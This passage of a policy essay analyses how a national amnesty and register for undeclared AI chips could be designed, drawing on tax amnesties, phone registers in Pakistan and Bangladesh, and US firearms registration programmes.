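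The draft treaty forbids governments from splitting up clusters to escape the duty, or rotating small stocks of chips between sites to defeat monitoring. This ban is harder to apply to a company, because a prosecutor would have to prove why it moved its chips. A national law could avoid the problem by counting all the chips that one owner controls, wherever they are. But then three companies with ten chips each in the same rented building would all be exempt, even though the building contains 30. The draft treaty counts all the chips in one place together. A national law could use both tests, with the owner reporting its total and the landlord reporting the building's, which would also let the government check one report against the other.

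### How long holders get

A short window leaves less time to hide chips or wait for news of police action, but companies need time to find out what they own. BIS gives a company 180 days to complete its account of a significant export breach. A chip law could set two deadlines, with a brief notice due by the first to secure the amnesty and a full list of serial numbers due by the second. A company still checking its servers at the first deadline would then keep its protection.

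The authority also has to visit some of the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 100 kilowatts, many of which may contain no AI chips. A country with 2 per cent of them would have 200 to 600. At 20 a week, inspectors would need 10 to 30 weeks to visit them all, so a 120-day window (about 17 weeks) might not be long enough.

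MIRI's researchers also consider a staged window. Sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have ten days to declare, those with more than 10,000 would have 40, and smaller sites would have later deadlines. This order suits intelligence agencies, which can find the largest sites first. But the researchers concede that staging could give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centres. Companies could use the extra time in the same way. An owner of 12,000 chips with 40 days to declare could move 3,000 to another building in the first month and declare only the rest.

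That problem is smaller if the rules on moving chips begin before the deadlines. Under the draft treaty, a government must announce any transfer at least 14 days in advance and wait for approval. If a national law required notice of every transfer from the first day, moving those 3,000 chips in secret would be an offence even before the deadlines. A state that wanted to cheat on a treaty would ignore the rule, so staging is safer for a national window than for a treaty.

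The draft's main text gives governments 120 days to locate every covered cluster, but its appendix estimates that finding those with 16 to 100 chips will take two years. A legislature should therefore set the holders' deadline to register separately from the authority's target for finding those who missed it. Otherwise the government will miss its deadline, and holders may conclude that theirs isn't serious either.

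### What holders declare and how they prove it

Under the draft treaty, the register lists the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and how they are connected. The connections matter because chips with slow links between them are much less useful for training a large model. Ansari rates a register that tracks each chip from factory to destruction as feasible in the near term, so the database is not the difficult part.

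An amnesty form should ask for little beyond that. Asking who the customers are or what the chips are used for would worry lawful holders, and neither is necessary for a count. Whether to ask for the seller's name is a harder choice, because it could lead investigators to a smuggling network, but some buyers would not register if they had to name a seller who may be a business partner or a dangerous criminal. Making the answer voluntary would mean fewer leads but more declarations, and investigators could still ask the manufacturer who first bought the chip with each serial number.

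The authority must also guard against people who declare too much. Suppose a dealer has 600 smuggled chips and declares 1,000, planning to import another 400 later and pass them off as part of the old stock. A cut-off date would make the later chips ineligible, but only an inspection would show that they weren't there yet. If a share *m* of the declared chips is missing and inspectors ask to see *k* of them at random, the chance that they notice is about

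1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ.

If 400 of 1,000 chips are missing, a sample of ten exposes the dealer more than 99 per cent of the time. If only 40 are missing, a sample of ten exposes the dealer 34 per cent of the time, and a sample of 50 does so 87 per cent of the time. Inspectors should come within days of the declaration, before the other chips can arrive.

Serial numbers on a form are weak evidence by themselves. In Bangladesh, officials found millions of phones using cloned identity numbers. If a chip can sign messages with its own secret key, the authority could send it a random number and check the signed reply, which is harder to fake than a label. An inspector would have to check older chips in person.

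### Keeping the register secret

A thief could use a complete register to find half a million dollars' worth of portable hardware, a competitor could use it to learn how much computing power a rival has, and a hostile government could use it to choose what to bomb. MIRI's researchers consider the last possibility an advantage, because chips gathered in known places are easier to watch and to strike in a crisis. They hope this would deter cheating, but a data-centre owner could reasonably see it as a reason not to register.

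The authority could take some simple precautions, such as storing locations separately from serial numbers and keeping the full list on computers with no internet connection. Repair shops and customs officers need to know only whether a chip is registered. For them, the authority could run each serial number through a one-way function that uses a secret key, and store only the results in a separate table. A shop would submit a serial number and get a yes or no, but a hacker who copied only the table could not recover the serial numbers from it. The key is needed because serial numbers are short enough that a hacker's computer could otherwise try them all.

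Bangladesh's phone register had problems even without being hacked. When it opened in January 2026, people looked themselves up and found 30, 40 or even 53 phones in their names, according to Prothom Alo's *NEIR*. The register linked phones to people through SIM cards, so it listed under a person's name every phone that had ever held a card bought with their identity number. It also dated many old records to the day officials loaded them. After the launch, an official said the government had ordered a new round of security tests. Prothom Alo's *Mobile phones with illegal, cloned IMEIs won't be blocked immediately under NEIR* reports that the government also limited how often a user could search.

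A chip register compiled from sales records could wrongly list companies as holders of servers they sold years ago. Companies should be able to correct their entries before prosecutors can use them. It would also be wise to finish the security tests before anyone submits a declaration.

### Fees and late penalties

Declaring within the window should be free. A fee would raise little money from chips people already own and would give small holders another reason not to declare. The authority could pay for the register with a charge on new chips, whose importers have to deal with officials anyway.

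The fine for missing the deadline should rise with the number of chips. A flat fine of $1 million would be half the value of 64 H100s but only 0.3 per cent of the value of 10,000. The loss from confiscation also grows with the size of the holding, so a law could combine confiscation with a fine set as a share of the chips' market price.

A company that discovers an undeclared server after the deadline will probably hide it if declaring late brings the same penalty as being caught. Allowing 30 days from the discovery to declare it would give the company a better option, if it could show it had no reason to know earlier. Pakistan has a standing procedure of this sort for unregistered phones, and its tax authority, the Federal Board of Revenue, publishes how to regularise them and the duty rates.

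### Rewards for coming forward

The cheapest inducement is to let holders keep their chips. In the worked case, a smuggler with $20 million of chips gets $18.8 million from declaring them with full forgiveness and $9.1 million from hiding them. If the authority wanted the smuggler to hand over the chips instead, it would have to forgive the sanction and also pay at least $9.3 million, which is about 47 per cent of the chips' value, or roughly $14,500 per H100.

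Buying chips makes more sense when the clusters are small or the chips are broken. MIRI's researchers suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them for a secret cluster. They expect payment and storage programmes to be very useful for finding clusters of about 16 to 100 chips, which satellites and power meters fail to detect. A good price could attract new smuggling, so the government should pay only for chips that were in the country before it announced the programme.

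The researchers also mention subsidised electricity. The 640 H100s in the worked case would draw about 640 kilowatts with cooling, or 5.6 million kilowatt-hours a year. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, halving the price would save the holder about $280,000 a year. This would cover the $200,000 cost of reporting and might please a lawful owner, but it would not persuade a smuggler facing a $15 million sanction to report.

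The government could promise to fit old chips with monitoring devices for free, but only at a later date. Baker and colleagues describe network taps and power sensors that could go on existing hardware, but many of these devices don't exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that developers could design and test one type of add-on in under two years. MIRI's researchers think retrofitting might take one to two years if governments are already tracking the chips. A retrofit is attractive to an owner who would otherwise have to admit inspectors or move its servers to a government-approved site, but it is a burden to an owner who currently faces no monitoring.

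Access to new chips is probably worth more than any of these to a growing company. Sellers could refuse to supply anyone who had not registered. A cloud company that owns $20 million of chips and plans to buy another $40 million next year would lose more from that refusal than from the confiscation of all the chips it owns. But the threat gives no reason to register to a company that export law already bars from buying chips, and many smugglers' customers went to smugglers because of that bar.

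### What phone registers show about refusing service

Pakistan and Bangladesh are among the countries that have tried to refuse service to unregistered phones. Every mobile phone has an identity number that the network can read when the phone connects, so an operator can block any phone that isn't on an approved list.

Pakistan launched such a system in December 2018. The regulator planned to stop registering non-compliant phones at the end of that month, but moved the date to 15 January 2019 after traders protested that they had already ordered stock, according to Dawn. Non-compliant phones in use by then would keep working for as long as they lasted, tied to the owner's number, as the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority's *Extension in DIRBS Deadline* explained. PhoneWorld's *50 Mn Illegal Devices Causing Security Threat & Revenue Loss Blocked* says that this amnesty covered more than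 100 million non-standard identity numbers. The networks recorded the phones automatically and their owners had to do nothing, so the figure is not evidence that people will declare what they own.

Blocking seems to have moved some trade into legal channels. The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority's *Illegal Import of Mobile Devices Significantly Curtailed Due to DIRBS* (2019) reported 7.64 million legal smartphone imports in the first eleven months of 2019, against 7.24 million in all of 2018. But 2018 was a weak year to compare with. The regulator's slides, published by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA (2023), show that legal imports of all devices fell from 21.4 million in 2016 to 12.1 million in 2018, then recovered to 16.3 million in 2019. Local production more than doubled in 2019, to 11.7 million, though it had been growing quickly before the system started. Imports and local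 production together rose by 62 per cent that year. The new system probably caused part of this rise, but it is not possible to tell how much from these figures.

Bangladesh has had much less success. It also promised not to disconnect phones already in use, as The Daily Ittefaq's *NEIR goes live from today, unregistered mobiles cut off* (2026) reported. Only traders had to declare existing stock, by submitting the identity numbers of their unsold phones, and many missed the mid-December deadline, according to The Financial Express' *NEIR implementation deferred to January 1* (2025). These traders resemble chip holders more than anyone else in either country does, because they had valuable goods, some of them smuggled, and a deadline for declaring them.

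During the traders' protests, a crowd attacked the regulator's headquarters and police arrested 45 people. Ten months after the launch, unofficial phones still worked freely and the regulator was waiting for the government's permission to begin blocking them, according to *Bangladesh's phone registry remains stalled as millions of cloned-identity devices stay connected* (2026). The regulator now hopes to restart on 1 January 2027, according to The Bangladesh Today's *NEIR rollout targets Tk 2,000cr tax evasion from illegal handsets* (2026). The technology for blocking phones was available, but the government would not use it against an organised trade. Chip resellers and data-centre operators are also few and well organised, so before a government threatens to cut them off, it should decide whether it will really do so.

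Refusing service is also less effective against chips than against phones, because a phone is nearly useless without a network, whereas a chip in a locked room can keep working without anyone's permission. The authority would have to rely on withholding things that the holder needs only occasionally, such as repairs, spare parts and software updates. The draft treaty would put location tracking into any update that contains performance or security fixes, which it expects to work mainly on individuals. Refusing updates also leaves unregistered servers easier for criminals to break into.

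### A specification for one country

The terms below are for a country that imports all its chips and already has about 150,000 H100-equivalents, as in the earlier example. Day 1 is the day the law takes effect.

| Choice | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Those on the US export-control list on the day the government announces the law | Importers already know the list, and it covers most chips worth smuggling |
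| Gaming cards | Exempt unless one building has more than 100 H100-equivalents of them | Leaves gamers and small studios alone, but covers a data centre built from gaming cards |
| Minimum holding | More than 16 H100-equivalents per owner or per building | Reaches a dealer with 64 chips and makes splitting harder |
| Cut-off date | Chips in the country when the government announces the law | Gives smugglers no reason to import more for the amnesty |
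| Transfers | 14 days' notice, from day 1 | Stops owners from secretly moving chips before they declare |
| Deadline for sites above 10,000 | Day 30 | They have good records and would be found anyway |
| Deadline for everyone else | Brief notice by day 60, full list by day 120 | Protects a company that is still checking its servers |
| Contents | Location, model, quantity, serial numbers and connections | Enough to count and trace chips without exposing customers |
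| Proof | Inspectors check 50 random chips per 1,000 declared, and at least ten per holder | Has an 87 per cent chance of noticing that 40 in 1,000 are missing |
| Updates | Every 90 days | Records breakdowns and replacements, since transfers need separate notice |
| Secrecy | Locations kept offline; yes-or-no searches for repairers and customs | Limits what a thief or spy could take |
| Fee | None | Small holders have the least to gain from declaring |
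| Past breaches | No prosecution or fine under national law; owners repay profits only on chips beyond their first 1,000 | Small holders need nearly full forgiveness, and large ones are easier to catch |
| Later seizure | The state pays 80 per cent of market value | Reassures lawful holders who fear confiscation |
| After the deadline | Confiscation, a fine of half the chips' value, and personal liability for directors who hid them | Grows with the holding and reaches the people behind a shell company |
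| Late discovery | 30 days to declare without a fine, if the holder had no reason to know | Gives an honest company an alternative to hiding |
| Service | Sellers, repairers and data-centre landlords must check the register | Makes hidden chips harder to keep running |

Under these terms, the smuggler with 640 chips would declare if it feared only its own government, but might not if it also feared the United States. Suppose American authorities would impose $10 million of its $15 million sanction, and the smuggler expects them to learn of its declaration. Declaring is then worth $8.8 million, slightly less than the $9.1 million from hiding, and nothing in the table changes that unless the United States agrees to honour the amnesty.

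## How the prospect of another amnesty affects compliance

The threat of confiscation after day 120 only works on holders who believe the government will carry it out. Suppose a company declares 500 chips in month eight. If officials seize them, other late holders will learn to keep quiet. If officials accept the declaration on the old terms, they add 500 chips to the register with almost no effort. A government that wants a complete register will be tempted to accept, and holders who foresee this have less reason to meet the deadline. Economists call this a commitment problem, because the government does best if everyone expects it to seize chips declared late, but once the deadline has passed it gains by accepting the declarations.

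Promising never to repeat an amnesty doesn't solve the problem. Leonard and Zeckhauser (1987) asked in *Amnesty, Enforcement, and Tax Policy* why an amnesty that made sense once would not make sense again. They added that an amnesty's benefits come at once and many of its drawbacks come later, so an administration that will soon leave office may offer too many amnesties. A government can also extend an existing amnesty, as Canada has repeatedly done for owners of banned guns.

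### When waiting pays

A hypothetical smuggler has $20 million of chips that will earn $10 million a year for two more years. Its customers don't care whether the chips are on the register. The smuggler expects being on the register to cost it $2.5 million a year, through leaks or later restrictions. Reporting the chips costs $0.2 million, while hiding them costs $0.5 million a year. Inspections start in the second year, when inspectors have a 15 per cent chance of finding hidden chips. If they find the chips, the smuggler loses that year's $10 million and pays $25 million in penalties, as in the worked case.

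The window forgives all past breaches, so declaring now is worth 20 − 5 − 0.2 = 14.8. Hiding for both years is worth 20 − 1 − 0.15 × 35 = 13.75. A smuggler that expects no other amnesty therefore declares.

Now suppose it thinks there is a probability *r* that the government will offer the same terms again just before the inspections start. If that happens, the smuggler can hide for a year and then declare, which is worth 9.5 + 7.3 = 16.8. It waits if

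16.8*r* + 13.75(1 − *r*) > 14.8,

which means that *r* is above about 0.34.

| Chance of detection in the second year | Value of hiding for both years ($ millions) | Waits if it puts the chance of another amnesty above |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13.75 | 34% |
| 20% | 12.0 | 58% |
| 30% | 8.5 | 76% |

Better detection makes waiting a worse bet, but it cannot deter a holder who is certain of another amnesty.

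The smuggler in the original worked case behaves differently, because its chips earn less when hidden. Over the same two years, declaring now is worth 18.8 to the smuggler, while waiting would be worth only 15.8 even if it were sure of another amnesty. It would therefore wait only if it hoped for better terms. If the current amnesty forgave half its sanction, it would wait if it thought the chance of the next one forgiving everything was above about 41 per cent. A government should therefore offer its best terms in the first amnesty.

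### What happened after tax amnesties

Most of the evidence on repeated amnesties comes from tax. Leonard and Zeckhauser argued that a tax amnesty combined with tougher enforcement "twists" the schedule of penalties, lowering them for a few months and raising them afterwards. An amnesty also makes it less risky to be honest in future, because someone who has hidden income for years may otherwise be afraid that an accurate return could raise questions about the earlier ones.

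Leonard and Zeckhauser's main example was Massachusetts, which held a tax amnesty from October 1983 to January 1984. Beforehand, the state publicly seized the assets of people it accused of not paying, and a new law allowed it to prosecute some evaders for felonies. The state gave one day's notice of the amnesty and presented it as a one-time offer. It collected $85 million from 52,000 applications, while the most optimistic official forecast had been $20 million. Over 60 per cent of the payments came from people who had never filed for the tax in question. The state also credited the whole programme with $480 million in extra voluntary payments over the next two years. But nobody knows what tougher enforcement would have raised without the amnesty, as Leonard and Zeckhauser acknowledged.

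Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of an amnesty from the effect of increased enforcement. *Amazing Grace* (Alm, McKee and Beck, 1990) found that people complied more after an amnesty with increased enforcement than after the same kind of increase alone. Later work also cites the study as evidence that a first amnesty lowers compliance, which presumably refers to amnesties without extra enforcement. Participants didn't risk prison, so the result is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

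In the theoretical model in *The Economics of Tax Amnesties* (Malik and Schwab, 1991), people report less income as an amnesty becomes more likely. *Tax Amnesties and Tax Revenues* (Alm and Beck, 1990), also a theoretical paper, found that an amnesty can reduce compliance if taxpayers expect another one with lax enforcement.

Past tax amnesties have mostly had disappointing results. In *Tax Amnesties*, Le Borgne and Baer (2008) reviewed theory, statistical studies and cases from several countries and US states for the International Monetary Fund. They concluded that successful amnesties are the exception, that the costs often exceed the benefits, and that the best results depended on improving the tax authority's ability to enforce the law. The Inter-American Development Bank found that in most of the cases it examined, the effect on revenue faded and compliance did not improve in later years.

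### How one amnesty leads to the next

American states held 130 tax amnesties between 1982 and 2018, an average of 2.6 per state (Bagirgan 2020, *Repeated Tax Amnesties*). Yet the early ones often came with a promise that there would be no more.

Bagirgan explains the repetition as an "expectation trap". In his model, taxpayers don't know whether their government is the kind that gives amnesties. When it gives one, they think another is more likely, so more of them evade tax. Once they have done so, the government has more to gain from another amnesty. Its gain is

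*B* = *w*(*τ* − *p*)² / (2 − *φ*)²,

where *w* is income, *τ* the tax rate, *p* the chance of catching an evader and *φ* the probability that taxpayers give to an amnesty. If *φ* rises from zero to one half, *B* rises by 78 per cent. An amnesty that costs $50 million to run might bring in $40 million if nobody expects it, but $71 million if people think it as likely as not. The government would not hold the unexpected amnesty but would hold the expected one. Total revenue is still lower than if nobody had expected an amnesty.

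The American record fits part of this model. The quarter of states with the largest predicted gains held an average of 3.67 amnesties each, compared with 2.08 in the quarter with the smallest, though this doesn't show that expectations caused the repetition. Ross and Buckwalter (2013) estimate more directly that 13 to 16.5 per cent of amnesty revenue came from strategic delinquency, meaning people who held back tax to take advantage of an amnesty. If that is right, the problem is real, but most of the revenue came from people who had not held back tax for this reason.

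Repeated amnesties don't always deter people from taking part. Indonesia had announced tax amnesties in 1964, 1984 and 2008, according to the tax-policy blog Austaxpolicy. Its 2016 amnesty still uncovered assets worth $359 billion, or 38 per cent of GDP, by Bagirgan's figures. Indonesia offered another in 2022.

### The case for an amnesty that never closes

If people expect another amnesty anyway, a government could offer a permanent one. *The desirability of a permanent tax amnesty* (Andreoni, 1991) showed that this can raise tax revenue even though it increases cheating. From 1919 to 1952, the United States had such a policy, which gave immunity from criminal prosecution to tax evaders who came forward and paid.

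In Andreoni's model, people decide whether to cheat on their taxes before they know whether they will have bad luck, such as an expense they cannot insure against. Some cheaters then have bad luck and are no longer willing to risk an audit, so they confess and pay. The amnesty tempts honest people to start cheating only if they think they may end up confessing. The government also recovers money from people who confess but would have cheated even without the amnesty. In his simplest example, the amnesty leads everyone to cheat at first, and it raises revenue only if more than half of taxpayers were already cheating.

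The amnesty also works as insurance, because it helps people most when they are worst off, so taxpayers as a whole can benefit even if revenue falls somewhat. Chip owners might similarly need an amnesty most after a distributor is arrested, or when a prospective buyer of their company demands clean paperwork.

A chip authority should be wary of Andreoni's conclusion, because it wants to know where the chips are, not to raise revenue. A policy that encouraged everyone to hide chips until something went wrong could bring in many declarations and still leave the register badly incomplete at any given time.

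### Offshore accounts and new information from banks

Amnesties for money hidden abroad are the closest parallel to a chip amnesty, because both target wealthy owners with good advisers. The US Internal Revenue Service ran such a programme in 2009 and opened another in 2012. According to Bagirgan's summary, Langenmayr (2017) found that the 2009 programme reduced compliance even years after it ended.

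*Coming Clean on Your Taxes* (Beer and de Mooij, 2023) summarises Langenmayr's model of voluntary disclosure, in which the option to wait for news about the risk of detection before coming forward tempts some honest taxpayers to evade. Langenmayr thought a disclosure programme could still be worthwhile if catching evaders costs the government much more than processing voluntary disclosures, and a survey of German tax inspectors suggested that it does.

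The number of people who joined the American programmes is not a reliable measure of what forgiveness achieved, because account owners were also losing their secrecy. The United States now requires foreign banks to report their American clients' accounts, and many other countries exchange bank data automatically. Beer and de Mooij cite an estimate that automatic exchange reduced foreign-owned deposits in offshore jurisdictions by 25 per cent. Some of that money may have moved elsewhere undeclared, but the estimate suggests that sharing information can change behaviour without an amnesty. *Voluntary Disclosure Programs* (Benedek, Grote and colleagues, 2022), an IMF guide for governments, says that automatic exchange should make disclosure programmes redundant once countries fully implement it.

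Beer and de Mooij's own model shows how the two work together. Suppose evaders who are caught pay three times the tax they owe, and the chance of catching them rises unexpectedly from 10 to 30 per cent. Some evaders will then pay up to 1.44 times the tax to come clean:

1 + (0.3 − 0.1)(3 − 1) / (1 − 0.1) = 1.44.

If the chance of detection hadn't changed, the government would have had to charge them less than it charges honest taxpayers.

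Beer and de Mooij suggest that a sudden improvement in detection might also make a one-time offer credible, because it gives the government a reason for an amnesty that will not recur. A chip authority could similarly open its registration window when it first obtains manufacturers' sales records, but it should not open the window before it has them. In a model by Stella (1991), a temporary amnesty usually fails because tax authorities tend to exaggerate how hard they will enforce the law later, and taxpayers don't believe them.

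### Why chips may differ from taxes

Tax falls due every year, so new taxpayers can always start evading in the hope of an amnesty. The stock of old chips, however, is fixed if the law has a cut-off date and manufacturers register every new chip. Owners who expect another amnesty could still delay declaring their chips, but the expectation would create fewer new breaches than it does with tax, except among smugglers who hope that the government will later move the cut-off date.

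But a chip holder gains something from delay that a taxpayer in Andreoni's model does not. If nothing is uncertain, that taxpayer never plans to cheat and then confess, because being honest from the start would be at least as good. The smuggler in the two-year example does plan this, because it avoids inspections and leaks for every year its chips stay off the register. The chips also get closer to the end of their useful lives while the smuggler waits, whereas an unpaid tax bill has no useful life to run out.

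Late registration also does more damage than late payment of tax. A taxpayer can make up for the delay with interest, but a company that registers a cluster after secretly training a dangerous model on it cannot undo the training. This harm makes delay worse for the public, but it also strengthens the case for accepting late declarations. Beer and de Mooij found that a disclosure programme that people expect is worthwhile only if evasion does harm beyond the lost revenue, and hidden chips can do such harm.

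Publicity may not help a chip amnesty as much as it helped state tax amnesties. Leonard and Zeckhauser noted that well-advised taxpayers could already get many penalties waived by confessing, so the states' success must have come largely from advertising the offer and announcing a crackdown. Companies with thousands of chips have export lawyers and would hear about an amnesty anyway. Because there are so few of these companies, each could also hope to negotiate its own deal after the deadline, particularly if its country had no other large cloud company.

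### Three ways to treat late declarers

The simplest rule is a final deadline. If holders believe in it, it brings in the most declarations soonest and gives companies a reason to finish checking their servers. Punishing those who miss it also seems fairer, since they have turned down a generous offer. Benedek and colleagues advise governments not to repeat a programme and to enforce the law fully afterwards, though they admit that it is very hard to convince people an amnesty won't be repeated. Starting inspections the day after the deadline would help. But there would be pressure to relax the rule as soon as a university or a hospital found a forgotten server.

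A penalty that rises with delay can discourage waiting even if holders expect the government to accept late declarations. Some programmes for bringing money home charged more the longer people waited, and the Netherlands bases its fine partly on how old the false or missing return is. In the two-year example, the smuggler gains at most $2 million by waiting a year, so a late charge of at least that much removes the reason to wait, even if the smuggler is certain that it can declare later. The charge must also stay below about $3 million, or a smuggler who has already waited will do better to keep hiding. If the chance of detection were 30 per cent instead of 15, the upper limit would be about $8 million. An authority therefore cannot raise the charge much unless it also gets better at finding chips.

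A permanent option to disclose, on worse terms than an amnesty, is best for people whose circumstances change. A company may buy a competitor and find smuggled chips in its data centre, or a new director may want to end a predecessor's scheme. The IMF's *An Economic Analysis of Tax Amnesties* (1989) also concluded that a reduced penalty for voluntary disclosure may generally be right, but that short amnesties are unlikely to raise enough revenue to justify the risk to future compliance. The main weakness of a permanent option is that smugglers can wait to disclose until they learn that the police are getting close. Excluding anyone already under investigation could prevent this, but South Africa had trouble proving that applicants to its tax programme knew they were under investigation. Benedek and colleagues suggest instead charging people under investigation a much higher penalty, which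 avoids the need to prove what they knew.

The best choice for a national chip register is probably to accept late declarations permanently, with a charge that rises over the first year and then stays at its highest level. Holders would know from the start what delay would cost, and the government would have less need for a second amnesty because holders could always declare late. A final deadline makes more sense for sites with more than 10,000 chips, because their owners can hardly claim to have overlooked the chips and the authority would probably find the sites anyway.

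## Firearms registers that let owners keep their weapons

Several American states have offered gun owners terms much like those of a chip amnesty. Owners who declare a newly restricted gun by a deadline may keep it, but possessing an undeclared one after that is a crime. Unlike the machine-gun owners of 1968, most of these owners bought their guns legally, so they are more like lawful but wary chip holders than smugglers.

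In most of these programmes, owners seem to have declared only a small share of the guns the law covered. The exact share is hard to estimate because the states could only guess how many guns went undeclared.

### Estimating how many guns the law covered

New York's SAFE Act of January 2013 required people to register the assault weapons they already owned (roughly, semi-automatic guns with certain military features). By June 2015, 23,847 people had registered 44,485 of them, according to The Trace's *Why the Low Turnout for New York's Assault Weapons Registry* (2015). The gun industry's trade association, the National Shooting Sports Foundation, estimated that as many as one million New Yorkers owned such weapons. If one million did, about 2.4 per cent of owners had registered.

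The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm (NRA-ILA) used a similar number but applied it to guns instead of people. Its *N.Y. Data Reveals Futility of Gun Registration Laws* (2015) puts the number of guns that New York owners should have registered at 1 million to 1.2 million, which gives a compliance rate of about 4 per cent. NRA-ILA's *SAFE Act under assault* (2015) cites another gun advocate's estimate of 2 million to 4 million guns, which would make the rate 1 or 2 per cent.

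All these estimates come from opponents of the law, who had a reason to prefer large numbers because they make the guns seem normal and the law seem a failure. New Yorkers Against Gun Violence (2015), which supports the law, commended the people who had registered. GBH's *Flouting the Law, Some New Yorkers Won't Register Guns* (2015) reported that nobody knows how many assault weapons New York has. The state police released the number of registered guns only after a court ordered them to.

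Connecticut's figures are just as uncertain. Its state police received 50,242 applications between July and December 2013, according to BuzzFeed's *There Are More Than 50,000 Assault Weapons in Connecticut*. The trade association's estimate for the state was 350,000, but sources disagree about what it counted. *Are The Wheels Coming Off In Connecticut?*, in the NRA magazine America's 1st Freedom, gives it as the number of residents who owned a banned weapon. Haar, in *Tens Of Thousands Flout Gun Registration Law, Risk Becoming Felons*, discusses it as a possible number of rifles, and guesses that the average owner had three or four. Owners applied to register 14 per cent of these guns if the state had 350,000 of them, but only 5 per cent if it had 350,000 owners with three guns each.

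Haar also reported a lower estimate based on sales. Retailers ran about 460,000 background checks on Connecticut rifle buyers between November 1998 and October 2013. About a quarter of the rifles sold in that period were AR-15s, a popular model that the law covered, which suggests the state had about 115,000 of them. The compliance rate would then be 44 per cent. But the 115,000 figure is probably too low, because it leaves out private sales and other models, and because rifle sales grew fastest in the last three years, when the AR-15 was most popular.

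The widest range of estimated registration rates comes from a federal programme for pistols fitted with stabilising braces. A brace is meant to strap a heavy pistol to the shooter's forearm, but many people used it as a shoulder stock. In January 2023 ATF, the federal firearms bureau, reclassified most of these guns as short-barrelled rifles, which owners must register under the 1934 National Firearms Act. ATF received just over 250,000 applications by the deadline. Gutowski's *Biden Brace Ban Sees Massive Non-Compliance, Drives Gun Group Signups* put the registration rate between 0.6 and 8 per cent.

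The bottom of that range is not credible. It relies on a Congressional Research Service report that put the number of braces at 10 million to 40 million. ATF's *Factoring Criteria for Firearms with Attached "Stabilizing Braces"* (2023) compared this estimate with the bureau's own production figures. American manufacturers made about 32.4 million pistols of every kind from 2013 to 2020, so 40 million braces would be more than one for each pistol. ATF also noted that the report gave no source or method. Senator Cassidy still used the 0.6 per cent figure in *Cassidy Letter to ATF on Braced Pistols* (2026). He also described the guns it covers as "successfully registered", although ATF had only counted applications.

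ATF's estimates changed too. Brace makers' sales figures suggested 3 million to 7 million braces. In 2023 ATF's experts thought the makers had inflated these figures, so ATF mainly used 3 million, which lowered the estimated cost of its rule. ATF's *Removing Factoring Criteria for Firearms with Attached "Stabilizing Braces"* (2026), which proposes repealing the rule, uses 7 million as its main estimate of future sales, which raises the estimated benefit of repeal. ATF argued that braced guns would be more popular once owners no longer had to register them. That argument is fair, but both choices favoured the policy ATF was defending at the time.

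Estimates of hidden chips have the same weakness. The draft superintelligence treaty's range of 100,000 to 1 million smuggled H100s is about as wide as the brace estimate and also comes without a method. Chip makers have reason to prefer a low number, and advocates of tighter export controls a high one. An authority can check such estimates against production, as ATF did, and this should be easier for AI chips because so few companies make them. The authority should publish its estimate and method before the amnesty window opens. Otherwise it and its critics can each choose the estimate that suits them once they know how many chips have been declared.

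### What the states offered and what they got

New Jersey set the harshest terms. Under its law, which took effect in May 1990, people could register a gun only if the state had approved that model for target shooting and they belonged to a rifle or pistol club. Everyone else had a year to sell the gun to a dealer or someone in another state, disable it, or surrender it. Both the NRA and gun-control advocates considered the law stricter than California's earlier ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toughest Ban on Assault Rifles in U.S. Takes Effect in N.J. Today*.

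In *Annual Report Concerning Assault Firearms*, New Jersey's attorney general, Del Tufo (1993), told the legislature that owners had registered 987 guns and disabled or surrendered another 946 by January 1993. The Los Angeles Times had put the number of affected owners at 300,000. Fewer than 1 per cent of them are therefore recorded as complying, but more may have done so, because owners who sold their guns out of state did not have to report the sale. Del Tufo thought selling out of state was arguably the most attractive option and admitted that nobody could count the guns that had left, so the state could not tell whether its law had removed a few hundred guns or tens of thousands.

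A chip authority can avoid this by requiring holders to report every chip they sell, export or scrap. The 14 days' notice of transfers in the specification for one country would cover sales and exports, and the regular updates could cover scrapped chips.

Connecticut let owners keep both their guns and their large-capacity magazines if they registered them by 1 January 2014. It received about 50 times as many applications as New Jersey had registrations, despite having less than half the population. The gentler terms probably explain some of the difference, but they cannot explain all of it, because the two programmes were more than 20 years apart and the AR-15 had become much more popular in between. The terms also mattered in the worked case for chips, where confiscation made hiding them more attractive.

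Illinois also let people keep guns they already owned. Its governor signed the law on 10 January 2023, and owners had to file an affidavit before 1 January 2024 through the online account they used for their gun licences, according to the Illinois State Police's *Protect Illinois Communities Act Emergency Rule Filed* (2023). They had three months to file, from the beginning of October. Owners had to list each gun's maker, model, serial number and calibre, and a false statement counted as perjury, NPR Illinois (2023) reported.

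In Illinois, 29,357 people declared 68,992 guns by the deadline, according to The Center Square's *About 1.2% of legal Illinois gun owners registered banned items before deadline*. That is 1.2 per cent of the state's 2.4 million licence holders, many of whom presumably didn't own any of the banned guns. The compliance rate would be about 12 per cent if one licence holder in ten had such a gun, or about 5 per cent if one in four did. The licence records don't show which is closer, because they list people and not guns.

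In Illinois, the number of people who had declared nearly doubled in the last week before the deadline. An authority looking at the figures in mid-December might have thought the programme hopeless and extended the deadline, which would have encouraged people to wait. Companies also leave filings until late, so a chip authority should expect a rush and have enough staff to handle it.

The table compares the American programmes.

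| Programme | Time to declare | Declared | Estimate of what the law covered | Share declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, 1990–91 | 1 year | 987 guns registered; 946 disabled or surrendered | 300,000 owners | Unknown, because owners could sell guns without reporting it |
| Connecticut, 2013 | 6 months | 50,242 applications | 115,000 to about 1 million guns | 5–44% |
| New York, 2013–14 | About 1 year | 44,485 guns | 1 million to 4 million guns | 1–4% |
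| Illinois, 2023 | 3 months | 68,992 guns | No estimate of guns | Unknown |
| Braced pistols, 2023 | 4 months | About 250,000 applications | 3 million to 7 million guns | 4–8% |

The last row understates how many people obeyed the rule, because it counts only applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* (2023) explained that owners of braced pistols could also comply by removing the brace, fitting a longer barrel, destroying the gun or handing it in.

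### How the courts rewarded people who waited

ATF made registering a braced pistol fairly attractive. It waived the usual $200 tax and gave owners 120 days to apply. According to Gutowski, it also hired staff to process the applications. The Washington Examiner reported that ATF expected most owners to register.

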